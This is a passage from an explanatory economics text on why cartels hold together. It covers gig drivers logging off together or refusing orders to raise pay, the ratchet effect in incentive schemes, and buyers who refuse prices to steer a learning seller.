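*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews empirical studies of cartels and finds that many survive. Theory cannot predict whether the temptation to cheat outweighs the profit from cooperating, but it identifies several conditions that make survival more likely.

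Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, calculate how these conditions affect the required discount factor. In their basic model, two sellers set prices instead of quantities. A seller that undercuts the other doubles its profit for one period and earns nothing afterwards, so the required discount factor is 1/2. They argue that the conditions matter in the same way when sellers choose quantities.

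**Members must be able to detect cheating.** The economist George Stigler objected in 1964 that they often can't. In the two-seller market above, a deviation lowers the price by $11.25, but a fall in demand could do the same. The usual reply is that sellers can respond to any suspiciously bad result with a temporary price war, whatever caused it. Ivaldi and colleagues consider a case where demand sometimes disappears for a period, so a seller with no customers can't tell whether its rival has undercut it. If demand disappears 10% of the time, the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.56, and if it disappears half the time, cooperation is impossible.

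Responding quickly does not necessarily help sellers collude. *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) proves that two sellers of the same good cannot collude on quantities if noisy information arrives continuously and they can react to it quickly. Sellers that react to every small signal start too many price wars by mistake. *Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring* (Kosenok, 2005) finds that two sellers can sustain the full cut in output if the noise in the price stays within a narrow enough range. *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo) reports that, in a laboratory Cournot game, faster responses no longer helped players collude when prices were noisy. Reliable records of each seller's output may therefore matter more than speed.

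**The punishment must be credible.** A price war hurts the sellers that start it, so they may prefer to forgive. Returning to the Nash equilibrium avoids part of this problem, because neither seller can then gain by forgiving on its own. Harsher punishments can also work if refusing to carry them out makes them last longer. For example, two sellers with no production costs could flood the market for one period, driving the price to zero, and then return to the full cut. If either failed to do so, both would have to flood it again the next period. This punishment lowers the threshold from 9/17 to 1/8.

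These replies deal with a seller that alone refuses to punish. They don't stop both sellers from agreeing to skip the punishment, and a seller that expects this has little reason to fear it. Collusion also depends on the form of the punishment. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2004), in *Collusion under Monitoring of Sales*, studied markets where firms can see each other's sales but not their prices, as in the lysine and vitamins cartels. They found that punishing all firms equally could not sustain any collusion, so the punishment had to treat firms differently.

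**Entry must be slow.** Suppose all five sellers in the Cournot market cooperate and earn $405 each. If one new seller with the same costs enters and the five keep cooperating, they earn $180 each, which is still more than the $165.31 each would earn if all six competed. A second entrant reduces their profit to $101.25 each, less than the $126.56 each would earn if all seven competed. The prospect of entry also weakens punishment, because a seller has less to lose from a price war if entrants will soon bring the price down.

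Levenstein and Suslow found that more sophisticated cartels raise barriers to entry, but that entry and changing economic conditions are bigger problems for cartels than cheating. The oil producers' group OPEC has faced competition from producers outside the group. DW's *Why UAE's OPEC exit is a blow to Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that OPEC once controlled more than half of the world's oil supply and now controls less than a third. Argus Media's *UAE calls time on Opec to chart its own path* lists rising output from other producers among the reasons OPEC's coordinated cuts have become less effective.

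**A joint cut is easier to sustain when members have similar costs and capacities.** A low-cost seller has less to fear from a price war because it can still make a profit at a price its rival can't match. Suppose buyers pay up to $50 for a unit that costs one seller $10 and the other $20. If the two split the market equally, the threshold is 0.67. Giving the low-cost seller a larger share can reduce it to 0.57, but if the other seller's share becomes too small, that seller will prefer to cheat.

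OPEC tried a similar solution with the United Arab Emirates, which complained about its quota in 2021. According to Energy Connects' *Beyond the quota*, OPEC gradually raised the country's allowance, which eased the dispute for a while. But by January 2026, the UAE could produce at least 4.85 million barrels a day and had a quota of 3.4 million. The UAE, which had more spare capacity for its size than any other member, left OPEC on 1 May.

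It is too early to judge whether leaving paid off, because war with Iran has disrupted exports from the Gulf. The Business Times' *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady* (2026) reported in November that most Gulf members of OPEC+, the wider alliance that includes Russia, were still producing well below their targets. Waters's *OPEC+ delays decision on production quotas* reports that the alliance has since postponed its review of members' capacity and its decision on future quotas.

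A joint cut in output is harder to sustain in a shrinking market, because cooperation depends on future profits. If profits in the two-seller Cournot market fall by 20% each period, the minimum discount factor that sustains cooperation rises from 0.53 to 0.66. If they halve each period, no amount of patience sustains it. Temporary swings in demand are easier to manage because sellers can agree on a smaller cut when demand is unusually high, which is when they are most tempted to cheat.

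Ivaldi and colleagues find that how sharply buyers cut back when the price rises has no effect on the threshold in their basic model, although sellers gain more from cooperating when buyers have few alternatives. Expectations of a lasting decline in demand can weaken a cartel before demand has fallen. According to DW, Jorge Leon, an analyst at the consultancy Rystad Energy, told reporters that with oil demand nearing a peak, low-cost producers were starting to see waiting inside a quota system as a loss.

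## Drivers who go offline or refuse orders to raise their pay

Ride-hailing and food-delivery companies use software to decide what each job pays. Uber fares include a *surge fee* that rises when too few drivers are available to meet demand. On the American delivery service DoorDash, drivers believe that the pay for an order goes up a little each time someone refuses it. Drivers have tried to exploit these rules by switching off their apps together or turning down low-paying orders. Like any group that jointly cuts output, they can lose if some of them keep working or if other drivers, who may be only a few minutes away, take the jobs.

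### Switching off the app

In 2017 the University of Warwick announced a study of how Uber drivers respond to being managed by software. Mareike Möhlmann, Ola Henfridsson and Lior Zalmanson interviewed drivers in London and New York and analysed 1,012 posts from an online drivers' forum. They found that drivers were organising to log off together in large numbers to trigger surge pricing. In one exchange, a driver told the others to stay logged off until the surge. When another warned that Uber would find out, the first replied that Uber already knew because this happened every week.

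Solman (2017) called such forum quotes "anecdata" in *How Uber drivers game the app and force surge pricing*, an article for the American broadcaster PBS. The quotes are good evidence that some drivers tried to create surges, but they don't show that fares went up as a result or how many drivers took part.

Better evidence comes from Reagan National Airport, near Washington, D.C. WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, a local television report from May 2019, describes 120 to 150 drivers waiting in a car park, sometimes for hours. Several times a night, they all switched off their apps for a minute or two, let the fare rise and switched them back on. According to Youn and Theodorou's (2019) ABC News report, *Lyft says drivers tampering with surge pricing could be booted*, one driver said on camera that they did this five minutes before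 planes landed and that it added $10, $12 or sometimes $19 to the fare.

Those drivers were anonymous and had a grievance, but two later studies support their account. Wells, Attoh and Cullen (2021), in *‘Just-in-Place’ Labor*, followed drivers in the Washington area for three years before a strike in May 2019 and for six months after it. They concluded that drivers at an airport car park had reworked Uber's pricing, "at least for a time". Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, recorded Uber's fares from Reagan National to the city's main railway station on 4 June 2019. During the evening the surge fee repeatedly jumped and fell back, with no apparent link to the number of passengers landing.

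If drivers timed their log-offs to flights, surges should have followed arrivals, but they didn't. Perhaps drivers also logged off at other times. Schröder and colleagues also had to estimate the number of riders from the seats on arriving aircraft, and that estimate may be inaccurate.

It is therefore fairly certain that drivers at Reagan National switched off their apps to raise fares, but how much they earned by doing so is uncertain. Zalmanson told ABC News that only Uber could detect the practice with near certainty.

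The evidence from other places is weaker. Digital Trends' *Uber drivers reportedly triggering higher fares through Surge Club* cites drivers who said the practice was happening across the United States, while Uber told ABC News that it was not widespread. Schröder and colleagues examined prices on 137 routes and found similar price patterns in several other cities, but these patterns alone cannot show what the drivers were doing.

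### A game between two drivers

Schröder and colleagues use a small game to show when logging off pays. Two drivers wait for an average of D riders, where D is between 1 and 2, and each driver can take one rider. If S drivers are online and S is less than D, the fare is

base fare + maximum surge × (D − S)/D

If S is at least D, riders pay only the base fare. The surge reaches its maximum when nobody is online.

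An idle power station earns nothing, but a driver can log off without giving up a ride. The pricing software counts the drivers online and reacts to changes after a short delay. A driver who comes back after the fare has risen can accept a rider at the higher fare before the software lowers it. The only risk is that a driver who stayed online will take the rider first.

If both drivers stay online, each has a D/2 chance of a ride at the base fare. If one logs off, the other is certain of a ride at the middle fare, and the one who logged off has a D − 1 chance of getting a leftover rider. If both log off and return together, each has a D/2 chance of a ride at the highest fare. The table shows each driver's average earnings in three cases with a base fare of $10.

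| Riders (D) and maximum surge | Fare with two, one and no drivers online | Both stay online | One logs off: online driver earns | One logs off: offline driver earns | Both log off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 riders, $5 | $10, $10.83, $15 | $6.00 each | $10.83 | $2.17 | $9.00 each |
| 1.5 riders, $10 | $10, $13.33, $20 | $7.50 each | $13.33 | $6.67 | $15.00 each |
| 1.8 riders, $10 | $10, $14.44, $20 | $9.00 each | $14.44 | $11.56 | $18.00 each |

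With 1.2 riders, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both drivers stay online. With 1.5 riders, it is a stag hunt, in which a driver gains by logging off only if the other does too. If the other driver logs off, a driver earns $15 by logging off and $13.33 by staying online. If the other stays online, logging off lowers a driver's earnings from $7.50 to $6.67.

With 1.8 riders, a driver earns more by logging off, whatever the other driver does. Logging off earns $11.56 instead of $9 if the other stays online, and $18 instead of $14.44 if the other logs off. The drivers don't need an agreement or trust, because there are nearly enough riders for both and a driver who returns late will probably still find one.

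This may explain why the drivers at Reagan National said they waited for planes. Logging off is riskiest when drivers far outnumber riders, as they did in the car park for much of the evening. A full flight brings more riders, which lowers that risk for a few minutes.

### When riders respond to the fare

These calculations assume that riders will pay any fare. That may be roughly true of a business traveller whose employer pays, but others will wait, take a taxi or catch a train. Louisville Public Media (2015) reported a researcher's observation that demand on Uber fell steeply during surges, leaving drivers idle.

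Schröder and colleagues add this response by letting the number of riders fall in a straight line as the fare rises:

riders who book = D × (1 − δ × surge fee)

δ is the share of riders who give up for each extra dollar. In the paper's most sensitive case, scaled to a $10 base fare, δ is 0.03, so a $10 surge makes 30% of riders give up.

In the case with 1.8 riders, this turns a game in which logging off always pays into a prisoner's dilemma. A driver who logs off alone now earns $8.09 instead of $9. If both log off, each earns $12.60, but either could earn $14.44 by staying online. If riders are only half as sensitive, logging off still always pays.

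Riders' sensitivity to price also affects whether a cap on the surge fee would help. Uber imposed a cap after the reports from Reagan National, and politicians in several places have discussed similar ones. Schröder and colleagues argue that a cap is ineffective and may backfire when riders are very sensitive to price.

Their own game supports the second claim better than the first. If two drivers share 1.5 riders who will pay any fare, a cap below $6 turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, and both drivers stay online. With two riders, a cap fails because a driver who logs off is still sure of a ride, so any surge is a gain.

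Lowering the cap on the surge can raise the fare when there are two drivers and two riders and each extra dollar drives away 3% of riders. With a maximum surge of $20, a driver who logs off alone earns $8 instead of $10, because too many riders leave, so both drivers stay online. With a maximum of $10, exactly one driver gains by logging off. With a maximum of $5, the fare can't rise enough to drive many riders away. A driver who logs off alone then earns $10.63 instead of $10, and once one driver is off, the other earns $12.75 by also logging off and $12.50 by staying online. Lowering the maximum from $20 to $5 therefore leads both drivers to log off, and the fare riders pay rises from $10 to $15.

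One real observation comes from Reagan National, where Schröder and colleagues recorded surges whose equal height they attribute to Uber's cap. This means the cap did not stop the surges, at least in the first weeks, though it presumably reduced what drivers could gain from each one.

### From two drivers to 150

When there are only two drivers, one of them can move the fare by several dollars by logging off. In a car park with 150 drivers and 150 riders, under the same formula with a $10 maximum surge, each driver can move it by only about 7 cents, so logging off is worthwhile only if a group does it together.

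Schröder and colleagues simulate such a group with 160 drivers at one location, where two riders a minute check the fare. Outside rush hour the base fare is $16 and a round trip takes about half an hour. Each rider will pay up to a personal limit between the base fare and $54, checks again every two minutes if the fare is too high, and gives up after ten minutes. Drivers log off when enough others are willing to join in and the fare is below the level best for the group. No driver stays offline for more than 20 minutes at a time.

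The simulation produces short, repeated surges outside rush hour, much like those at the airport. During rush hour, the fare stays high without anyone logging off, because trips take longer and fewer drivers are free.

The group can gain a lot. With those limits on what riders will pay, revenue is highest at a fare of $27. About 29% of riders would refuse that fare, but revenue per potential rider would rise from $16 to about $19.

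However, the simulation assumes that drivers cooperate without explaining why they would. Its drivers follow a rule that is best for the group, although each would earn more by staying online while the others log off. Logging back on quickly doesn't help either, because the simulated fare adjusts immediately. A single operator running all 160 cars would not have this problem, but independent drivers need some way to enforce cooperation.

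Drivers who wait in the same car park every night can agree on when to go offline and may notice who stays online. Wells and colleagues argue that Uber normally keeps its drivers isolated from each other, and that gathering them in one place allowed them to organise.

### Refusing orders below $7

Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, DoorDash drivers in Pennsylvania's Lehigh Valley, noticed that when one driver declined an order, the platform offered it to another for slightly more money. In October 2019 they started a Facebook group called #DeclineNow, which urged drivers to refuse any order that paid less than $7. The lowest pay at the time was $3, according to Bloomberg News' *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021). By 2021 the group had about 40,000 members.

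When a driver refuses an order, the pay increase goes to whoever gets the next offer, so members gain only if others refuse orders too. The group's moderators suspended people who questioned the $7 rule, and one former moderator said she had suspended hundreds. Veena Dubal, a law professor who studies gig work, told Bloomberg News that such shaming may have contributed to any success the campaign has had, because people rarely stick to collective action without some penalty for leaving it.

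Members said they had raised pay across the country, but Bloomberg News found no reliable way to measure the effect. Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay* gives the most specific figures, from a comparison that drivers ran themselves. Those who accepted every order earned $12.41 an hour before expenses, and those who chose their orders earned $21.15. Each figure covers a little over nine hours of work.

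*Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) cites this comparison as evidence that the strategy works. The comparison does suggest that selective drivers earn more, but a driver who skips bad orders and waits for good ones would earn more even if refusals never changed the pay for any order. To show that the campaign raised pay, one would have to compare what DoorDash offered for similar orders in places with many refusals and places with few.

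By the same distinction, only some of this conduct is withholding. Levy told Bloomberg News that he rejected about 99% of offers, quickly declining low-paying jobs to find enough lucrative ones to keep him busy. Much of that would make sense even if refusing orders never raised their pay. So would refusing orders that lose money, which made up nearly a third of DoorDash orders after basic expenses in a survey by the campaign group Working Washington, also cited by Sigg and colleagues. Drivers are withholding when they refuse a profitable $5 order, with nothing better in sight, so that the next driver gets $5.25.

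### Who gets a refused order

Sigg and colleagues built a mathematical model of the campaign. One order arrives each minute, and the platform offers it to a random idle driver for $4. Participants refuse anything below $7, and the other drivers accept any offer. After each refusal, the platform raises the pay by $0.25 and again offers the order to a random idle driver, possibly the one who just refused. Each delivery takes 30 minutes and covers six miles, which costs the driver $3.60 in fuel and wear at 60 cents a mile.

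Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The $7 floor comes from the campaign, and the delivery time comes from Working Washington's survey. The $0.25 step comes from drivers' reports on online forums, and the number of orders is a guess.

An order must go through 12 refusals to rise from $4 to $7. A participant delivers it only if the platform picks a participant 13 times in a row. If q is the share of idle drivers who are participants, the chance of this is

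q¹³

If half of the idle drivers participate (q = 0.5), they get about one order in 8,000. If 90% participate, they get about one in four. To get half the orders, they need about 95% of the idle drivers.

Drivers who don't participate benefit from the refusals. A non-participant who accepts an order receives $4.25 on average when q is 0.5 and $5.14 when q is 0.9. Sigg and colleagues call this increase the spillover effect.

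The spillover disappears if there are no spare drivers. When 30 or fewer drivers serve 30 orders every half hour, each driver gets a new order as soon as they finish the last one, and at most one driver is idle at a time. If that driver is a participant, the platform has nobody else to ask, so it keeps raising its offer until the offer reaches $7. The driver is pivotal in the same way as a power station whose output the grid needs to meet demand.

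Sigg and colleagues prove four theorems about the model. The first is that drivers as a whole always earn more with the campaign than without it, no matter how many take part or how many spare drivers there are. Someone always delivers an order if a driver is free, and refusals can only raise its pay.

The second and third theorems cover a shortage of drivers, including an exact match between drivers and orders. Free riders then gain nothing, since a non-participant is offered every order at $4. Participants earn more than non-participants by

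orders per driver per hour × ($7 − $4)

Each driver completes two orders an hour, so the difference is $6. After car costs, participants earn $6.80 an hour and non-participants earn $0.80.

The fourth theorem gives a condition under which participants still earn more than the others when there are spare drivers. Let d be the number of drivers divided by the number needed to serve every order, and let a be the share of drivers who participate. Let k be the profit on an order at $4 and K the profit at $7, which are $0.40 and $3.40 here, and let R be the spillover averaged over all orders. Provided that k is positive, participants earn more if

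d < 1/(1 − a) × [1 − a(k + R)/((1 − a)K + ak)]

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, although in simulations the true boundary lies close to it. Since the part in square brackets is less than 1, the condition can hold only if the drivers who don't join are too few to deliver every order alone. That means more than half must join when there are twice as many drivers as the orders require, and more than 80% when there are five times as many.

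### When there are too many drivers

The table applies the model to three groups of drivers and shows their hourly earnings from these low-paying orders after car costs. The last two rows are approximate and use the typical mix of idle drivers.

| Drivers | Participants | Each driver without the campaign | Each participant | Each non-participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | $0.80 | $6.80 | $0.80 |
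| 36 | 27 | $0.67 | about $5.40 | about $2.60 |
| 90 | 45 | $0.27 | about $0.10 | about $1.40 |

With 36 drivers, the nine non-participants can deliver less than a third of the orders, so the pay for most orders reaches $7. With 90 drivers, the 45 non-participants can deliver all of them. The campaign still raises average earnings, as the first theorem implies, but all of the gain goes to non-participants, and participants earn less than they would without the campaign.

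The last row may be closer to real conditions. Sigg and colleagues cite research that counted between 200 and 650 ride-hailing drivers for fewer than 75 jobs in a large Asian city. A campaign there would need more than three in five drivers if there were 200, and nearly nine in ten if there were 650, before the fourth theorem would guarantee participants any gain.

The model may somewhat underestimate how well the campaign would work, because it lets the platform pick from every idle driver. When Sigg and colleagues limited each order to ten nearby drivers, participants did better and the campaign needed fewer members. With only ten drivers to choose from, the platform is less likely to find one who will take a low-paying order.

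Sigg and colleagues suggest that participants work in shifts. Suppose 60 drivers are available, 48 of them participate, and orders require only 30. If the participants split into two shifts, 24 of them work at a time alongside the 12 non-participants, making 36 drivers. With four shifts, the total falls to 24, which creates a shortage and gives participants the full $6 advantage.

But shifts also reduce the share of working drivers who refuse cheap orders, from 80% to 67% with two shifts and to 50% with four. In the simulations, more shifts help only when enough drivers take part, and the share needed is higher in larger workforces. Shifts are also harder to organise than refusals, which a driver can make alone, because they require people to give up hours when they might want to work. The model also assumes that orders arrive at the same rate all day, so drivers on a night shift have as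 much work as those working at dinner time.

### Customers who leave

The model assumes that customers wait for their food no matter how many drivers refuse the order. DoorDash told Bloomberg News that coordinated refusals slow deliveries. Sigg and colleagues quote the activist James Farrar, who reported that the British service Deliveroo raised its offer for one job from £6.04 to £9.20 after 90 minutes of refusals. His example supports the idea that refusals raise pay, but few customers will wait that long for a meal.

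If 5% of customers cancelled after each refusal, about 46% of orders would be cancelled before reaching $7. Participants could absorb these losses during a shortage, because another order would soon arrive. When there are spare drivers, each cancellation would leave less work to share. The four-shift plan has a similar problem, because 24 drivers doing the work of 30 leave one order in five undelivered, and the model omits the possibility that those customers switch to another service.

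Schröder and colleagues allow riders to leave, but only for the current trip. If a rider who faces several surge prices at the airport starts taking the train every time, the drivers lose future income that neither the two-driver game nor the simulation includes.

### New drivers

Both models also hold the number of drivers fixed, although a higher fare is supposed to attract more. *Surge pricing*, a theoretical paper on fares that vary across a city, notes that raising the fare in one place turns away some local riders and can draw drivers from the whole city. *Colorado Lyft and Uber drivers strike at Denver International Airport, demand reform*, an article in People's World, reports that the strikers' absence set off surge pricing, which drew other drivers to the airport. At Reagan National, a log-off of a minute or two left drivers elsewhere little time to arrive, which may be one reason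 the participants kept it so short.

A campaign like #DeclineNow has to last for months, which makes it easier to undermine. Dubal told Bloomberg News that companies offer bonuses to new drivers, who know nothing about the campaign and undercut it.

Recruiting a modest number of drivers can be enough to sharply reduce participants' earnings. Suppose 15 of 30 drivers participate and earn $6.80 an hour, and the platform recruits another 15 who accept every order. The 30 non-participants can now deliver nearly all the orders, and participants' earnings fall below $1.50 an hour. Participants cannot prevent this recruitment, although the platform has to pay for it and the new drivers earn little once the bonuses end.

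### Platforms that change the rule

A platform can also change what drivers see and what happens when they refuse an order. DoorDash said drivers are always free to reject orders, but it gives "Top Dasher" status to those who accept at least 70% of them and meet other targets. According to Vice, the rewards include priority for new orders and permission to work at busy times when the app limits the number of drivers. A driver who loses this status may get fewer offers of every kind, whereas in the model a refusal has no effect on later offers.

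DoorDash also hides part of the tip on some orders until the driver has delivered them. The company said this promotes fairness by giving more drivers a chance at valuable deliveries. Hiding tips also makes it harder for drivers to hold to a $7 minimum, because an order that appears to pay $6 may turn out to pay $12. Some drivers responded by running an old version of the app on a second phone, which revealed the full amount.

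Ride-hailing companies have relied more on threats. After the WJLA report, Lyft said that manipulating fares violated its guidelines and that drivers who did it could lose their accounts. Uber said it did not permit the practice and had technical safeguards against it, but gave ABC News no details. Drivers have reason to take such threats seriously. Common Dreams reported a union's statement that 34 drivers had been permanently banned from Nashville's airport after a protest in which participants turned off their apps. The protest was political, not an attempt to raise fares, but the bans show how easily drivers can lose access to an airport.

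The most far-reaching change would be to stop using one fare that everyone can see. In both models, drivers know the rule, see the price rise and receive the increase. Consumer Reports (2026) had volunteers look up the same Uber and Lyft routes at the same time and found that the prices quoted to riders differed by as much as 50% on some routes. It did not measure drivers' pay. But if companies also calculate pay separately for each driver, as Dubal and others argue they increasingly do, drivers who log off together will find it much harder to tell whether they have raised their pay.

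## Doing less now to face easier terms later

Drivers who log off together at an airport can raise their fares within minutes. If a platform sets each driver's pay from that driver's own past choices, a driver can also gain more slowly by refusing low offers. A driver who accepts a $4 order today may see more $4 offers next month. Refusing the order can therefore raise the driver's earnings over time, even if no other driver refuses it and its price never rises.

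The best-known example comes from planned economies. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) describes central planners who revised a factory's incentive scheme after seeing how much it produced. Managers expected this and produced less, to avoid a more demanding scheme later.

### When the target follows output

Weitzman's *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1980) gave examples of the ratchet effect in which the planner commits in advance to a rule for revising targets, as Freixas and colleagues note. A simple rule of this kind shows how large the effect can be.

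Suppose a worker earns $10 for every unit above a target and loses $10 for every unit below it. After each period, the target moves a fraction λ of the way towards the latest output:

new target = old target + λ × (output − old target)

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the worker makes one extra unit today, then goes back to their usual output. The extra unit earns $10 now but raises the next target by half a unit, which costs the worker $5. That increase then halves each period, to a quarter of a unit and then an eighth, which costs another $2.50 and $1.25.

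For any bonus b, the later losses are bλ, then bλ(1 − λ), then bλ(1 − λ)², and so on. If δ is again the value today of a dollar that arrives next period, the losses are worth

b × δλ × [1 + δ(1 − λ) + δ²(1 − λ)² + …] = b × δλ/(1 − δ + δλ)

Subtracting this from b gives the true value of an extra unit:

b × (1 − δ)/(1 − δ + δλ)

When δ is 0.9 and λ is 0.5, this is 0.1/0.55, or 18% of the stated bonus. The worker gains $10 today and gives up $8.18 later. The table shows the percentage for other values of δ and λ.

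| Discount factor (δ) | Target moves 10% of the way | Target moves 50% of the way | Target moves all the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 67% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 18% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 2% | 1% |

Patient workers have the weakest incentive to produce more. If a worker doesn't discount the future, the later losses add up to exactly $10 however slowly the target moves, so an extra unit is worth nothing. Frequent reviews have a similar effect, because people discount next month less than next year. If δ is 0.9 per year, holding the same review every month instead of every year cuts the value of an extra unit from 18% of the bonus to less than 2%.

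Suppose the first unit costs the worker 10 cents in effort, the second 20 cents and so on. With a fixed target the worker makes 100 units, because the hundredth costs $10, the full value of a unit. With the moving target the worker stops at 18. The lower output is withholding, because the worker would go back to 100 if the target stopped moving. The motive to withhold weakens as the job nears its end. An extra unit is worth $5.50 in the second-to-last period and the full $10 in the last.

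### Why the planner doesn't just fix the target

A planner that understood this formula would want to leave the target unchanged. But Freixas and colleagues argue that planners usually can't commit to any rule for later targets. Once a planner learns that a factory can produce more, it wants to demand more.

In their model, a firm has either high or low productivity, and only the firm knows which. The planner pays it a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit. If the planner knew the firm's productivity, it would choose the fixed sum so that the firm just broke even. When it doesn't know, it has to pay enough to keep a low-productivity firm operating, and a high-productivity firm makes a profit on the same terms. This profit is larger when the planner thinks low productivity is more likely.

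A productive firm therefore has a reason to look unproductive in the first of the model's two periods. Whether it does so depends on the circumstances. To get the firm to reveal its productivity, the planner may have to offer a first-period scheme that would be too generous if there were no second period.

In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) found that it is much harder to prevent a firm from hiding its ability when that ability can take any value in a range. In their model, a regulator needs a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods. The regulator sees the project's cost, but not the firm's ability or how hard its managers work to save money.

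An example with two firms shows why. Without any effort to save money, the project would cost Firm A $10 million and Firm B $10.1 million. Saving *e* million dollars takes effort from the managers equivalent to a loss of e²/2 million dollars. In the first year, the regulator pays a fixed price and lets the firm keep whatever it saves. Either firm does best by saving $1 million, so A delivers the project for $9 million and B for $9.1 million. The regulator can then tell from the cost which firm it is dealing with. In the second year, it pays the firm its known cost plus $500,000 for its managers' effort, which leaves no profit.

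Firm A can do better by delivering the project for $9.1 million in the first year. It keeps $100,000 less in savings, but its managers' effort costs $95,000 less, so it loses only $5,000. The regulator mistakes it for Firm B and offers it B's terms in the second year. Those terms give A a profit of $95,000, because A can reach B's cost with less effort.

The regulator could offer a reward for delivering at $9 million. Ignoring discounting, A would need at least $90,000. But B would also deliver at $9 million for that reward, since doing so would cost it only $5,000, and it could then quit before the second year.

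If only two abilities are possible, the regulator can require any firm that claims to be A to reach a cost so low that B would find it too expensive to match. In this example the required costs must differ by at least $950,000, although the firms' abilities differ by only $100,000. If their abilities differed by $10,000, the gap would have to be even larger, at $995,000. With a continuous range of abilities, the regulator can't set required costs nearly $1 million apart for every pair of neighbouring abilities.

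Laffont and Tirole prove that when ability can take any value in a range, no first-period scheme gets every type of firm to reveal its ability. If the range is narrow, the regulator's best scheme leaves many types indistinguishable, even when the best scheme for a one-period relationship would separate them all.

A regulator that could commit itself for both periods would offer the same scheme twice and ignore what it learned in between, so the ratchet effect would disappear. But governments can't always bind their successors, and private contracts can't cover every new task or technology. Laffont and Tirole mention a case they heard from a colleague, in which garment workers at Levi's hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive.

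### Other employers and other workers

The firm in this model gains nothing elsewhere from a good record. Laffont and Tirole contrast it with a worker whose pay depends on what competing employers infer from past performance, and who therefore tries to appear capable. In experiments reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) observed substantial ratchet effects when there was no competition. Competition nearly eliminated them, whether market conditions favoured the firms or the workers.

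Even an employer without competitors may be able to keep its promises if it deals with many workers. In *Turning the Ratchet*, Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2025) study an employer that can commit only to contracts for the current period. Each worker has a high or low cost of production and keeps it private. If the employer breaks a promise to one worker, all the others see this, and those who haven't yet revealed a low cost never do.

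The employer therefore has a reason to keep its word as long as it has more to learn. Low-cost workers have to reveal themselves a few at a time, because if they all did so at once, the employer would have nothing to lose by exploiting them.

An employer at first rewards a worker who reveals low costs, asking for a large output but paying as if the worker's costs were high. Both output and pay then decline until the employer covers only the worker's actual costs. The employer would prefer to pay the whole reward immediately, while a contract binds it. But a high-cost worker could then claim to have low costs, take the money and leave, as Firm B would.

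Ekmekci and colleagues find that this works only if the information still to come is worth more to the employer than the cost of keeping its promises. If everyone is patient enough, either all low-cost workers eventually reveal themselves or none do.

Workers who hear about broken promises can more safely show what they can do, so communication discourages them from restricting output, although it can help a cartel do so. Ekmekci and colleagues suggest that organisations might benefit from encouraging employees to talk to each other. This depends on broken promises being easy to recognise, so an employer that quietly gives its best workers harder assignments may escape punishment.

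### What managers report about their targets

The ratchet effect is difficult to measure in real companies because a higher target may not be harder to meet. Suppose a manager sells 100 units against a target of 90 and also wins a customer who will buy another 20 units a year. If the next target is 105, the manager can expect to sell 120 units and beat it by 15 instead of 10.

*The Ratchet Effect* addresses this problem using nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019. It uses a mathematical model to show that earlier tests could find a ratchet effect where there was none. It proposes testing whether good performance makes managers see their next target as more difficult.

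The surveys confirmed that companies raise targets after good performance. But managers who had performed well tended to see their next target as less difficult, so the study rejects the ratchet effect for this group. The pattern was stronger where successful managers had more private information about future performance and where long-term commitments were more credible. The role of commitment fits the theory, since managers have less reason to hide good results when their employer can credibly promise not to exploit them.

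These results are good evidence that raising targets after a good year does not, by itself, discourage effort. They don't rule out the ratchet effect in other jobs, because the study covers senior managers and executives, who may have more power to negotiate their targets than workers on piece rates. The study also relies on managers' own judgements of difficulty.

### Buyers who refuse good prices

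A buyer can refuse a price it would otherwise accept so that a seller who learns from the buyer's choices charges less later. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed studied this problem in 2013. Whether refusing benefits the buyer depends largely on how patient it is.

Suppose a seller offers a buyer one item a day, starting at $8. If the buyer accepts, the price stays at $8. If the buyer refuses, the seller concludes that $8 is too much and lowers the price to $5 for good. A buyer who values the item at $10 gains $2 a day by accepting and $5 a day, starting tomorrow, by refusing once. Refusing pays if

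5δ/(1 − δ) > 2/(1 − δ)

which means that δ must be above 0.4.

The seller can protect itself by waiting for several refusals before it lowers the price. If it waits for n refusals, the buyer gains by refusing only if 5δⁿ is more than 2. With a δ of 0.9, the buyer gains if the seller waits for eight refusals or fewer. A seller that waits for nine can therefore sell to this buyer at $8 from the first day. If δ is 0.99, the seller has to wait for 92.

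Waiting to lower the price costs the seller money when a buyer really can't afford $8. A buyer who values the item at $6 will refuse for nine days before the price falls, and the seller loses the $45 in sales it could have made by charging $5 on those days.

A buyer who doesn't discount the future is harder to deal with. Over 100 days, a buyer who values the item at $10 gains $200 by accepting $8 from the start. Refusing n times first gains the buyer 5 × (100 − n) dollars, which is more than $200 for up to 59 refusals. Over 1,000 days, the buyer would refuse up to 599 times. The seller's wait, and its losses on buyers who can't afford $8, must therefore grow in proportion to the length of the relationship, whereas nine refusals are enough with the impatient buyer however long the relationship lasts.

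Personalised prices give each buyer the most influence, because the seller then learns about each of them separately.

Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, calculate how much the learning party can lose from such influence. In their game, a leader sets incentives for a follower over T rounds. The leader estimates the follower's private type from past actions, which it observes imprecisely. The follower can steer this estimate by departing from its best action for the current round. Its loss from doing so grows with the square of the departure, so small departures hurt it little.

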